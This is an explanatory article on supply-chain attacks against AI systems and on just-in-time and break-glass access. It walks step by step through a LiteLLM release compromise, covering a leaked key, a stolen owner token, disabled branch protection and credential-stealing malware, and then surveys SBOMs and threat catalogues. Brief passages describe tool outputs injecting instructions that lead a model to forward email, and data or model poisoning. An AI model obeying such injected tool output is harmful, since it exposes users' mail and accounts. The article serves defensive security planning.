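# Supply-Chain Attacks on AI Systems, and Temporary and Emergency Access

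## What the AI supply chain is, and what temporary and emergency access are

An organisation that runs an AI system has usually written only a small part of it. The AI supply chain is everything that goes into the system from outside the organisation: code packages, build tools, data, model files, agent tools, services and hardware. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with one of these before it reaches the organisation. The organisation and the supplier's other customers then receive the tampered part through routine installs and updates.

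In many of these attacks, the attacker steals passwords and keys, and what they can do with them depends on what each one permits and how long it works. Access control, the rules on who may do what in a computer system, is therefore part of the defence. Just-in-time (JIT) access is permission that a person or program requests for a stated task and that expires automatically after a short time. Break-glass access is an emergency override of the normal rules. It is meant to be rare and easy to notice, and its use is reviewed afterwards.

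### One application and its suppliers

Suppose a small online shop builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about their orders. Its programmers write a few thousand lines of code, which rely on ready-made pieces of code called packages. They download these from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Packages rely on other packages, so a team that chose ten may well have installed a hundred. The team distributes the finished program as a container image, a single file that bundles the program with everything it needs to run. They built their image on top of a stranger's, which they downloaded from another registry, Docker Hub. Packages and images are both artefacts, files that somebody builds and passes on.

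The language model comes from outside too. The shop sends each question over the internet to a model provider and pays by use, though it could instead download a set of model weights, the numbers that training produces, from the registry Hugging Face. The shop has accounts with two providers and runs an AI gateway between them and its own code. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes a gateway as a layer that lets traffic move when one provider goes down. To do this, the gateway has to hold the shop's keys for both providers. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, gets about 23 million downloads a week.

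When a customer types "where is my parcel?", the question goes to a hosting company's server. The shop's code looks up the order in a database managed by another company, and the gateway forwards the text to a model provider. The model calls an agent tool, a small program that queries the courier, and the answer travels back the same way. A tampered part anywhere on this route may be able to read what passes through it, and often the keys stored nearby. Security agencies from eight countries have jointly published advice on such dependencies, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* names the agencies. New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the components as data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

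### Credentials, and the machinery that publishes software

A credential is a password, key or token that a person or program uses to prove its identity to a system. A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy, including a thief. A credential's scope is the set of systems it gives access to and the actions it permits on them. Scope can range from reading a single folder of code to deleting all of a company's data.

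Heaton (2026) points out in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* that copies of a small software firm's keys sit in the hosting platform's settings page, the database console, the AI gateway, and every laptop and build machine with the firm's tooling installed. His examples come from a single week in October 2026, when six suppliers told customers that secrets had leaked. At one of them, the deployment platform Zeabur, an attacker read around 3.2 million records of environment variables belonging to 321,810 accounts. Environment variables are the settings in which most applications keep their keys.

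Zeabur also shows why credentials need rotation, which means replacing a credential and making the old one invalid. Its administrator tokens had no expiry date, and nobody had changed them since January 2024. The company missed them when it rotated credentials after an earlier breach in August. Deleted credentials can also keep working for a while. Researchers at the security firm Aikido created and deleted Google API keys in ten trials, sending requests throughout, and the deleted keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable*. Aikido advises allowing half an hour for a deletion to take effect and watching for unexpected use during that time.

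Some of the most valuable credentials belong to automated systems. A build pipeline, often called CI/CD, is the system that tests, builds, signs and publishes software. It needs a token to upload to each registry, and a careless set-up exposes those tokens to every tool that runs in the pipeline. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. According to the company, a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy ran in its pipeline with access to the environment variables, and the attackers used the secrets they found there to gain access to the release process.

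Two safeguards protect a pipeline, and the first controls what goes into it. Programmers keep their code in a repository, usually on a site such as GitHub, and work on parallel copies of it called branches. Branch protection sets rules for who may change an important branch and how. For example, a rule might say that nobody may change the release branch until a colleague has read the change.

In code signing, the publisher's software computes a signature from the released file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. A signature is not evidence that the file is harmless. LiteLLM (2026) admitted that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious release. Provenance, a signed record of which source and build process produced an artefact, gives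 customers more to check, but it helps only if somebody checks it. The signing key is also another credential that can be compromised. LiteLLM replaced its key two days after the attack and in November switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline uses a fresh key for each release and stores none.

### Standing, just-in-time and break-glass access

Standing access is permission that stays on even when no one is using it. The programmer who set up the shop's order database two years ago can still read all of it from her laptop, though she now works on the website and nobody decided that she should keep that access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) calls this privilege creep. People and programs accumulate more permissions than their work requires because granting a permission is easier than revoking one. In one of the paper's cases, a breach at Microsoft,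 the attackers started from an old test account outside the production systems. The account still had access to an application with elevated permissions, which the attackers used to reach corporate mailboxes. The paper comes from a company with its own alternative to promote, but the mechanism it describes is not much disputed.

Under just-in-time (JIT) access, the same programmer normally cannot get into the order database. When a customer complains of a double charge, the programmer asks to read the payments table for one hour and gives the complaint as her reason. A colleague agrees, and the system grants her access, which expires automatically after an hour. This example also uses two-person approval, a rule that one person's request takes effect only when another person agrees. JIT access can also work without a second person, if an automatic rule decides.

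Now suppose that at four in the morning the database is failing, and the sign-in service she would use to request access is failing too. Her colleague cannot log in to approve a request either. Break-glass access is meant for this situation. She repairs the database using an emergency credential that the firm prepared months ago. Using it alerts everyone responsible. The next day her colleagues review the audit log, which records who did what and when, and replace the credential.

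An approver being at lunch is not an emergency that justifies using a break-glass credential. *Navigating the break glass process in cloud operations* (2024), an article from the technology consultancy Grid Dynamics, gives three criteria for a true break-glass case: the circumstances are rare, delay will cause significant damage, and no existing process covers them. A slow approval fails the third criterion because a process already exists. If that process is too slow for the work, the solution is to make it faster, with more approvers or an automatic rule for low-risk requests. A dangerous action is not necessarily an emergency either. Deleting a customer's data at the customer's request is destructive and irreversible, but the company knows in advance that such requests will come, and can write and test a routine for them.

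The distinction is less clear in practice. Grid Dynamics concedes that the most common reason for elevated access is probably an urgent and legitimate need for data that the rules keep from staff. It recommends allowing the override once, then building an ordinary process for the next time. An example from hospitals shows what can happen without such a process. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of research on health care staff, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 workers, about 45% of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Emergencies can hardly account for that many records. More likely, the normal rules did not fit the way staff worked, and the override had become their usual way to open records.

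### Where break-glass comes from

Break-glass access is named after the pane of glass around a fire alarm. The pane is easy to break, but nobody breaks it by accident or without others noticing. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018) explains how the idea applies to medical records. Most people want their records kept private but would want them opened if they were unconscious in an emergency room. A break-glass system can open the record to specified people and logs who looked and when.

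Health care uses this name for two problems. In the first, a doctor has logged in normally but lacks permission for a particular patient. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from three associations of medical equipment makers, addresses the second, in which the login fails and the operator of a scanner still needs to get in. Both problems also arise in AI systems, and they require different tools. An extra button on the screen solves the doctor's problem, but the operator cannot get to that screen without logging in. American health-privacy rules require some kind of emergency procedure.

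The theory came from computer science. Dean Povey, a researcher in Brisbane, observed in 1999 that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) gives the example of an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline, but somebody has changed the printer's configuration and the only person with permission to change it back can't be found. Povey divided actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which the rules forbid, and questionable ones, which may be proper but need privileges the user does not normally have. Conventional systems refuse all questionable actions. An "optimistic" system allows and records them, and an administrator reviews them later and undoes them if necessary.

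According to Povey, this works only if the organisation can generally trust its users, questionable actions are infrequent, and an administrator can repair the damage. His design centred on the third condition. Every questionable action had to have a compensating action that would return the data to a valid state, and the log had to hold enough information to carry it out. He thought the approach suited health care, where time matters, but not accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit.

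Povey's scheme protects data against wrongful changes, but it transfers badly to secrets. An administrator can undo a change to a printer configuration but can't undo the theft of a key. The closest equivalent of a compensating action for a stolen credential is rotation, which blocks future use of the credential but doesn't recover what the thief has already copied. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, describe the general problem more evenly than Povey did: too little access amounts to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, and too much invites a breach.

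### How stolen keys connect the two subjects

Attackers may compromise a supplier to steal its customers' credentials. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malicious LiteLLM release collected credentials for major cloud services, code repositories and remote logins, along with saved browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. On machines that ran the gateway, it also tried to extract the stored provider keys from the database.

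Attackers use what they steal in one attack to carry out the next. In August 2025, someone added password-stealing code to Nx, a popular build tool, and the malicious versions stayed on npm for five hours and twenty minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes a second wave, disclosed by researchers two days after the first malicious version appeared, in which attackers used the stolen credentials to make companies' private repositories public. They mainly used a type of GitHub token that gives prolonged access.

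JIT access counters this by leaving fewer credentials to find. On a machine where nobody has requested access that day, malware finds few valid credentials, and those soon expire. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the LiteLLM release. A one-hour credential would have expired by then, but one that lasted a working day would still have been valid. Short lifetimes don't help against malware that uses a credential immediately, or that stays on the machine and waits for the next one, and the LiteLLM payload did load tools for running further code remotely. Tying each token to a second key that stays with the intended program is a partial defense, because a copied token then fails elsewhere. Okta, which sells identity software, offers this.

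JIT access depends on a working sign-in service, a working request system and often an approver who is awake. Any of these can fail, so the organisation needs an override that works without them. Grid Dynamics concludes that the emergency route must rely on almost no other people or systems and must be exempt from expiry and clean-up rules, which in effect makes it standing access. An organisation that has removed its other permanent keys may therefore still keep one or two of the most powerful, and a thief who finds them needs no others. Bistolfi and colleagues regard the need for emergency access as a common excuse for keeping standing privileges. They propose emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request them, with several people approving each request. But this again depends on approvers and a request system, and the emergency may be that one of these has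 failed.

Some permissions work as overrides without being called that. For example, the owner of a GitHub organisation can switch off its branch protection at any time, without an emergency or a second person's approval. At LiteLLM, an attacker obtained an owner's token and, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, switched off branch protection before changing the release process.

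## The LiteLLM attack of October 2026, step by step

The attacker had the owner's token because of a mistake that LiteLLM made in May 2026 and only partly corrected. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack from that mistake to the malicious release. Jensen and Wang both work for LiteLLM, Jensen as its director of security, and outsiders can check only parts of their account. It is still more reliable than LiteLLM's first explanation, which was wrong in places. On 21 and 22 October, the company believed that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server open to the internet. News reports from those two days repeat this explanation, which LiteLLM replaced on 23 October.

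### 27 May: a key becomes public

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM saved a configuration file to a public repository on GitHub. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code and propose changes to repositories.

The staff noticed quickly and overwrote the change, which removed the file from the repository's visible history. They marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting does little to protect a key that has been public even briefly, since anyone may have copied it. GitHub can also keep an overwritten change available to people who know its identifier, and Jensen and Wang link to this one in their post. The key still worked when the attacker used it 136 days later.

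Missing control: a check that somebody had actually revoked the key.

### 10 October: one key leads to three GitHub accounts

The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. The experimental platform held a personal token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which made it one of the most powerful credentials in the company. According to IT-Administrator, the organisation had two owners. LiteLLM could instead have created a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and limited its token to proposing changes in a few repositories.

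The attacker logged in to the platform with the master key on 10 October and copied the token, which was the kind that GitHub's command-line program receives when a person logs in. GitHub normally asks owners to prove their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but not when they use a command-line token, because the owner has already passed the two-factor check at login. The attacker therefore did not need the owner's second factor, and now had full control of every repository.

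Missing control: a service account with a narrowly scoped token.

The attacker next used the build pipeline to collect more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts this at 22:11 UTC on the same day. The attacker added pipeline instructions to throwaway branches in two repositories. The pipeline ran them and sent the secrets it held to an address the attacker controlled. This took about a minute, and within minutes the attacker had deleted the records of both runs.

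The secrets included the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had repeated its earlier mistake of giving an automated system credentials that belonged to people. Branch protection didn't help because it covers the important branches, and the attacker had created new ones. The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys to model providers.

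Missing control: a rule that withholds the pipeline's secrets from code that nobody has reviewed.

### 21 October: the attacker changes the release process

The next step in LiteLLM's account came ten and a half days later. By then the company had rebuilt its release process after an earlier compromise in March. According to IT-Administrator, releases ran through a private repository, PyPI accepted packages only from the approved pipeline, and the pipeline signed its container images. Publishing also required an account tied to one laptop in the office.

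The attacker wanted this process to fetch its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a malicious repository the attacker had prepared, instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. With several stolen identities, the attacker could propose the change under one name and approve it under another, so that it would look like routine work. But the release repository restricted approvals so tightly that the attacker could not get the change accepted.

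The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. The Hacker News reports that this happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, just after three in the morning in California.

Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach, since switching off a protection leaves a conspicuous entry in the audit log. But LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malicious release was public, so the entry did not alert anyone in time. An automatic alarm whenever an owner disabled branch protection would have given the company at least half an hour's warning, if it had woken somebody.

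Bypassed control: mandatory review of changes to the release process, which one owner could switch off alone.

### Two stolen accounts pass for two people

Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account approves it. That account works only on one physical device in the office, so a thief who copies its token cannot use it elsewhere. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release between them, so that it could release more often and deliver fixes for older versions.

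The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. This satisfied the two-person approval rule because LiteLLM's system could only check that the request and the approval came from different accounts.

Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with an owner's token could also have relaxed or removed the device rule. They think the attacker used separate accounts to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit log. On that reading, the relaxation made the attack less conspicuous, but the attack would have been possible without it. The attacker had held the tokens since 10 October and struck in the same week as the change, which may be a coincidence.

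Relaxed control: approval from an account locked to a device in the office.

### The pipeline signs the malware

At 11:39 UTC the pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI. Seven minutes later it published the container images on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. The attacker didn't need a PyPI password or a copy of the signing key, because the pipeline did the signing and uploading.

Reading the official source code of version 1.107.0 on GitHub would have revealed nothing wrong. The Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security compared that code with the package on PyPI and found three extra files in the package, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, with the extra hyphen. A program that compared this name with the expected one could have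 blocked the release before publication, or a customer's installation afterwards.

Missing control: a comparison of the recorded source with the expected one.

At 11:53 the attacker used a third engineer's account to begin deleting the records of the release runs. This left investigators with fewer logs, but they still worked out the sequence in two days, so enough evidence must have survived elsewhere.

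Missing control: a copy of the run records that engineers' accounts cannot delete.

### What the release did on customers' machines

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used Python's startup hooks, files that Python runs automatically each time it starts. Starting any Python program in the affected environment triggered the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. This included pip, the standard tool for installing packages and checking which versions are present. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) notes that an administrator who used pip to look for the bad version would set off the malware.

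GMO Flatt Security found a program of about 1,200 lines that collected secrets, with sixteen modules for different kinds. A separate backdoor checked a file on GitHub every hour for the server to contact, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. Removing the release from the registries therefore did not protect machines that had already installed it.

This also determines the order of the clean-up. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files without starting Python, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the environment from scratch with version 1.106.2. Credential rotation comes after that, because the backdoor could have stolen any new credentials that an administrator put on a machine before cleaning it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company wanted users to rotate every password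 and access key that the affected computer could reach.

The attacker's first known use of the stolen Amazon cloud credentials was to find out which AI models each account could run. The cloud security company Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. This fits the attacker's earlier search of LiteLLM's own systems, which also concentrated on keys to AI models. According to Martin, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. That is weak evidence of how many breaches there were, since victims may not have noticed yet and often prefer to keep quiet.

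### How long the release stayed available

The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the images were on Docker Hub for two hours and 34 minutes. The times below come mainly from The Hacker News. The time when LiteLLM found out comes from Jensen and Wang, and the time for GitHub's container registry comes from TecnoAndroid.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Minutes after the PyPI release |
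|---|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | Attacker switches off branch protection and changes the release process | 91 to 31 before |
| 11:39 | Pipeline publishes the package on PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | Pipeline publishes the container images | 7 |
| 11:53 | Attacker starts deleting the run records | 14 |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 27 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release | About 80 |
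| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package | 104 |
| 13:51 | GitHub's container registry no longer serves the bad images | 132 |
| 14:20 | Docker Hub no longer serves the bad images | 161 |

Several outside security companies had spotted the release within six minutes, TecnoAndroid reports, which would be before the Docker images appeared. Most of the delay came afterwards. LiteLLM became aware of the problem shortly before six in the morning in California, nearly an hour after Machluf's report.

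PyPI quarantined the package within about half an hour of that. Docker Hub took almost an hour longer, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to its account there. Keeping that group small is sensible because it gives attackers fewer credentials to steal, but on 21 October it meant that the staff who were awake and knew about the malware could not remove it. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), a public warning from another security company, appeared at 13:41, when Docker Hub was still serving the bad images to anyone who requested the latest version.

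Missing control: a person on call, or an emergency credential, with the power to withdraw an image.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad version. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 23 million downloads a week, PyPI would deliver roughly 240,000 copies in 104 minutes, so these were about one in five downloads. Many of the others were probably by users whose settings specify an exact older version. The 49,000 figure is a poor guide to the number of victims because it leaves out the Docker images and may include many downloads by the same build pipeline.

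Some users were protected without anyone having to recognise the malware. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, told @IT that none of the service's users were harmed. This is credible because PyPI withdrew the release long before the three days ended. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were also unaffected.

### An improvised emergency response

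LiteLLM first locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. When it suspected that the attacker was using its engineers' GitHub accounts, it removed every member except one from its GitHub organisation. It temporarily promoted the remaining member's account to owner because it was confident that the attacker had not affected that account.

This was a drastic but effective way to cut off the stolen tokens. A personal GitHub token can do only what its owner may do, so once LiteLLM removed a person from the organisation, that person's token no longer gave control of the company's repositories. The company could do this without first finding out which tokens the attacker had, but its engineers also lost access until it could safely reinstate them.

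The single remaining account was in effect break-glass access, except that LiteLLM had to choose it during the emergency. The choice was risky because the company did not yet know for certain how the tokens had leaked, and some of what it believed then turned out to be wrong. If the attacker had also held a token for the trusted account, LiteLLM would have made the attacker the only owner of its GitHub organisation.

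Missing control: an emergency owner account, prepared in advance and kept away from everyday tools.

From then on, LiteLLM assumed the attacker had all of the organisation's tokens, keys and login devices. It began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and outside suppliers, including many it had no particular reason to suspect. On 23 October it said it was ready to issue a safe release by the end of that day.

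### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

After replacing its image-signing key, the company published the new key's fingerprint, a short code that lets users confirm they have the right key. It later switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Both changes protect against the theft of a signing key, but neither would have stopped this attack, because the pipeline applied a genuine signature to malicious files.

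LiteLLM also announced a private registry through which organisations will receive fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. Its main purpose is to let them upgrade before attackers with AI agents can study the published fix and exploit the flaw. Whether it would also protect customers against a repeat of the October attack depends on who can change the pipeline that feeds it.

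LiteLLM's later post, *What we are changing after October 21*, discusses why its work after March had not prevented the second attack. *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's notice about the March incident, describes a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates. In October, those gates stopped the attacker from getting a change approved in the ordinary way, but they did not apply to an owner, which is a large part of why the second attack succeeded.

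## Listing an AI system's suppliers and sorting the attacks

On 21 October 2026, companies that heard about the malicious LiteLLM release had to find out whether they ran LiteLLM, which version, and on which machines. Some may have had it only as a dependency of another package, and looking for it with pip could start the malware. A company with an up-to-date inventory could search that first. The first task is therefore to list everything the system takes from outside, including models, data and hosted services.

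### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and organisations from 13 other countries agreed in July on what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer and licence, the identifiers that vulnerability databases use for it, the components it depends on, a hash, and the method that produced the hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, so a company can check that its file is the one on the list.

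In practice, a program makes the list too. It can read the project's record of required packages before the build or examine the finished container image afterwards. For the online shop described earlier, the first method finds the packages its programmers asked for. The second also finds what was already in the stranger's image that the shop built on. CISA wants every SBOM to state the stage at which it was made, and wants a new one for each release. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and customers should accept either.

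AI systems need more fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries, published a set of 50 in May. The fields for a model include the hash of its weights, its licence, its training methods and any earlier model it was made from. Each dataset gets its own record, with its origin, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it contains personal or other sensitive data. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges developers to "Know Your Supplier" for all the data components of an AI system, not only its training data. For the shop, these would include any help pages that its assistant looks up.

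A scan can't fill in most of these fields. A file of weights doesn't show where the training data came from, so the customer depends on what the producer discloses, often in a model card, a short description published with the model. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a non-profit security organisation's widely used list of risks, warns that model cards give no guarantee of where a model came from.

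Both sets of fields are voluntary. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The joint guidance from eight countries goes further than the law for AI by advising organisations to require and maintain both an SBOM and an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents (ASD's ACSC, 2025, Australian edition).

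### What the list misses

Indirect dependencies are the oldest gap. The 2021 American standard required only top-level components, so a team could comply by listing only the packages it had chosen itself. The 2026 version requires components at every level. Customers use an SBOM to rule out newly reported flaws. If the flawed component isn't listed, they should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them, but that conclusion may be wrong if the list is incomplete. CISA therefore wants the maker of the list to mark what is unknown and, separately, what is known but withheld.

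An SBOM also describes a finished product, but some dangerous software never becomes part of one. In March, attackers got into LiteLLM's pipeline through Trivy, a scanner that only examined the code during the build. A product's SBOM need not include such a tool, or anything a programmer has installed on a laptop, so the company has to list these separately.

Remote services are harder still, because the shop has no copy of a hosted model to hash and the provider may change the model at any time. In the G7 field for data flows, the shop can record which outside services it uses and what it sends to them, but it can't check that description. CISA concedes that cloud services change so often that a fresh SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. Agents that look up tools or prompts while they run add to the problem. *OWASP ASI04*, from the security vendor PointGuard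 AI, says that traditional SBOM tools can't catch parts loaded this way.

A customer can't tell from even a complete list whether a component is safe. A hash of LiteLLM 1.107.0 taken from PyPI would have matched the malicious package, since that was the package the pipeline had built. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and has to be used with tools that look for known vulnerabilities.

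For a defender, the most awkward omission is that none of the 50 fields records which credentials a component can read. The working group considered a field for how much an AI system decides by itself, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that countries may handle the matter differently. A company that wants to know which supplier could hurt it most has to add a column for credential access to the inventory itself.

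### Three classes of attack

Attacks can be sorted by the part that the attacker tampers with, and three classes are enough:

- code and build tools
- data, weights and model files
- agent tools, outside services and hardware

The classes differ in how much the customer can check. A programmer can read code and compare a package with its source. The customer can hash model weights, but reading them reveals little about how the model will behave. With a remote service or a chip, the customer usually has nothing to examine, so it has to limit what the supplier can reach.

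Agent tools are harder to classify because many of them are ordinary packages. A malicious tool that steals files when it runs may as well count as code. But unlike with other packages, the model also reads an agent tool's description and output, so the tool can do harm through the model without running any malicious code on the customer's machine.

Other sources use more than the three classes above. The joint government guidance lists five kinds of component. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) also lists five, but it separates out the run-time environment, the software that connects a model to its hardware. This draws attention to model conversion, a step that is easy to forget. People often convert a model into a smaller version before using it, which creates another chance to tamper with it. In the three classes above,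 conversion belongs with model files.

Defenders will meet terms from three widely used published catalogues. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 supply-chain threats in four groups. ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues methods for attacking AI. Its main supply-chain entry, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, has six subdivisions. OWASP has one list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents.

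| Class | Cisco's 22 threats | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and build tools | Dependency and distribution compromise (5) | AI software; container registries | Supply-chain entry in the language-model list |
| Data, weights and model files | Artefact and format vulnerabilities (7); model manipulation and tampering (5) | Data; models | Same entry for models from outside; separate entry for data and model poisoning |
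| Agent tools, services and hardware | No group; a separate list has 14 threats to agent tools | Agent tools; hardware | Same entry for cloud hosting and devices; supply-chain entry in the agent list for tools |
| Effects once the part is in use | Operational and runtime threats (5) | Separate entries outside supply chain | Separate entries, such as disclosure of sensitive information |

The ATLAS column will probably become outdated first. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases.

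### Where the catalogues disagree

Sources differ most on whether to include ordinary software. ATLAS restricts its entry to the "unique portions of the AI supply chain", which on a strict reading covers LiteLLM but not Trivy. That restriction makes sense for a catalogue of attacks on AI, but it is a poor guide to what a company should put in its inventory. The Cisco list is better for that purpose because it includes build pipelines.

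Poisoning means tampering with data or a model so that the model misbehaves. Cisco counts it as a supply-chain threat, while OWASP lists it separately but acknowledges the overlap. The 2026 edition of OWASP's language-model list puts supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on new examples. The classification should depend on whose data was altered. It is a supply-chain attack if a stranger alters a dataset before the shop downloads it, but not if an employee alters the shop's own records, since no supplier is involved, even though the model may end up just as damaged.

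The classification of agent tools varies even more between catalogues. Many of these tools connect to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Cisco lists MCP threats separately. OWASP puts agent tools in its second list, where, according to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, the supply-chain entry covers any outside tool, data source or connector that an agent loads. ATLAS includes tools in its supply-chain entry, but MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* places tampering with a tool already in use under persistence, the methods attackers use to keep their access to a system. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes another entry, for a supplier who publishes something harmless and sends out a malicious update once people have adopted it. ATLAS is organised around the steps of an attack, so one incident can appear under several headings. Totals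 of "supply-chain attacks" from different catalogues are therefore not comparable.

Some of the listed risks involve no attacker. ASD's ACSC includes low-quality and biased data, and OWASP includes licensing problems and suppliers who change their terms so that they can train on customers' data. A buyer should still ask about these risks. ACSC's guidance also covers evasion attacks, in which somebody sends a finished model an input designed to fool it. The attacker doesn't need to compromise a supplier, but the guidance presumably includes these attacks because developers can prepare for them during training.

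Chang and colleagues compare the catalogues, but their ratings deserve some caution. They rate ATLAS, OWASP and two other bodies of guidance as "partial" on supply chain and give their own framework the top rating on all seven dimensions. Yet none of their 22 threats concerns hardware, which ATLAS covers. They also rate ATLAS "no" on agents and tools, but that was out of date within months; Cunningham and Dotter describe expanded coverage of agents by April 2026.

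### Ranking suppliers by reach

A company has to work out for itself which of its suppliers matters most, because a catalogue doesn't include that information. It can do this by going through its inventory and supposing that each supplier in turn has become hostile. For each one, it checks whether the supplier's code runs on the company's machines, which credentials are stored on those machines, what information passes through the supplier, and what the supplier could change.

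Suppose the online shop has grown. It still has an AI gateway with keys for two model providers, but it now answers routine questions with an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) running on its own server. It has fine-tuned this model on a dataset of customer-service conversations from Hugging Face. The model can use two agent tools. One runs on the courier's computers and looks up parcels, and the other runs on the shop's server and can read and send email from the support mailbox.

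| Rank | Supplier | What it could read | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI gateway | Both providers' keys, all questions and answers, other secrets on its server | Run any code there, spend the shop's money, alter answers |
| 2 | Mailbox tool | All support email, including password-reset links | Write to customers as the shop, take over accounts that reset by email |
| 3 | Open-weight model | The conversations it handles | Give false answers, misuse both tools |
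| 4 | Courier tool | Parcel numbers | Return false information, or instructions that the model may follow |
| 5 | Dataset | Nothing | Change how the model behaves after fine-tuning |

The gateway comes first because it is a program with a network connection and a store of keys. A bad version that arrives in a routine update can copy the keys and send them away within seconds. The model gets much more attention, but its weights are only numbers and can't open a connection or read a file by themselves. A hostile model can act only through its answers and its tools, so the shop largely decides how much harm it can do.

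This order depends on the set-up. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file. A model supplier using such a format can do whatever a program on the server that loads it can do, and if the gateway runs there too, the two rank equally. ASD's ACSC recommends formats that can't carry code and finds few drawbacks to them. The model could come first if the shop let it issue refunds without approval and the gateway held only keys with low spending limits.

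The mailbox tool ranks above the model because its supplier's code uses the mailbox credential directly, whether or not the model calls it. Mailboxes also often contain more credentials, and MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists email among the sources that attackers search through an agent's tools. The courier tool sees only parcel numbers, but the model reads its replies, and a hostile reply might cause the model to forward somebody's email. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool* explains that tools attract attackers because one compromised tool can give access to whatever the agent's other tools can reach.

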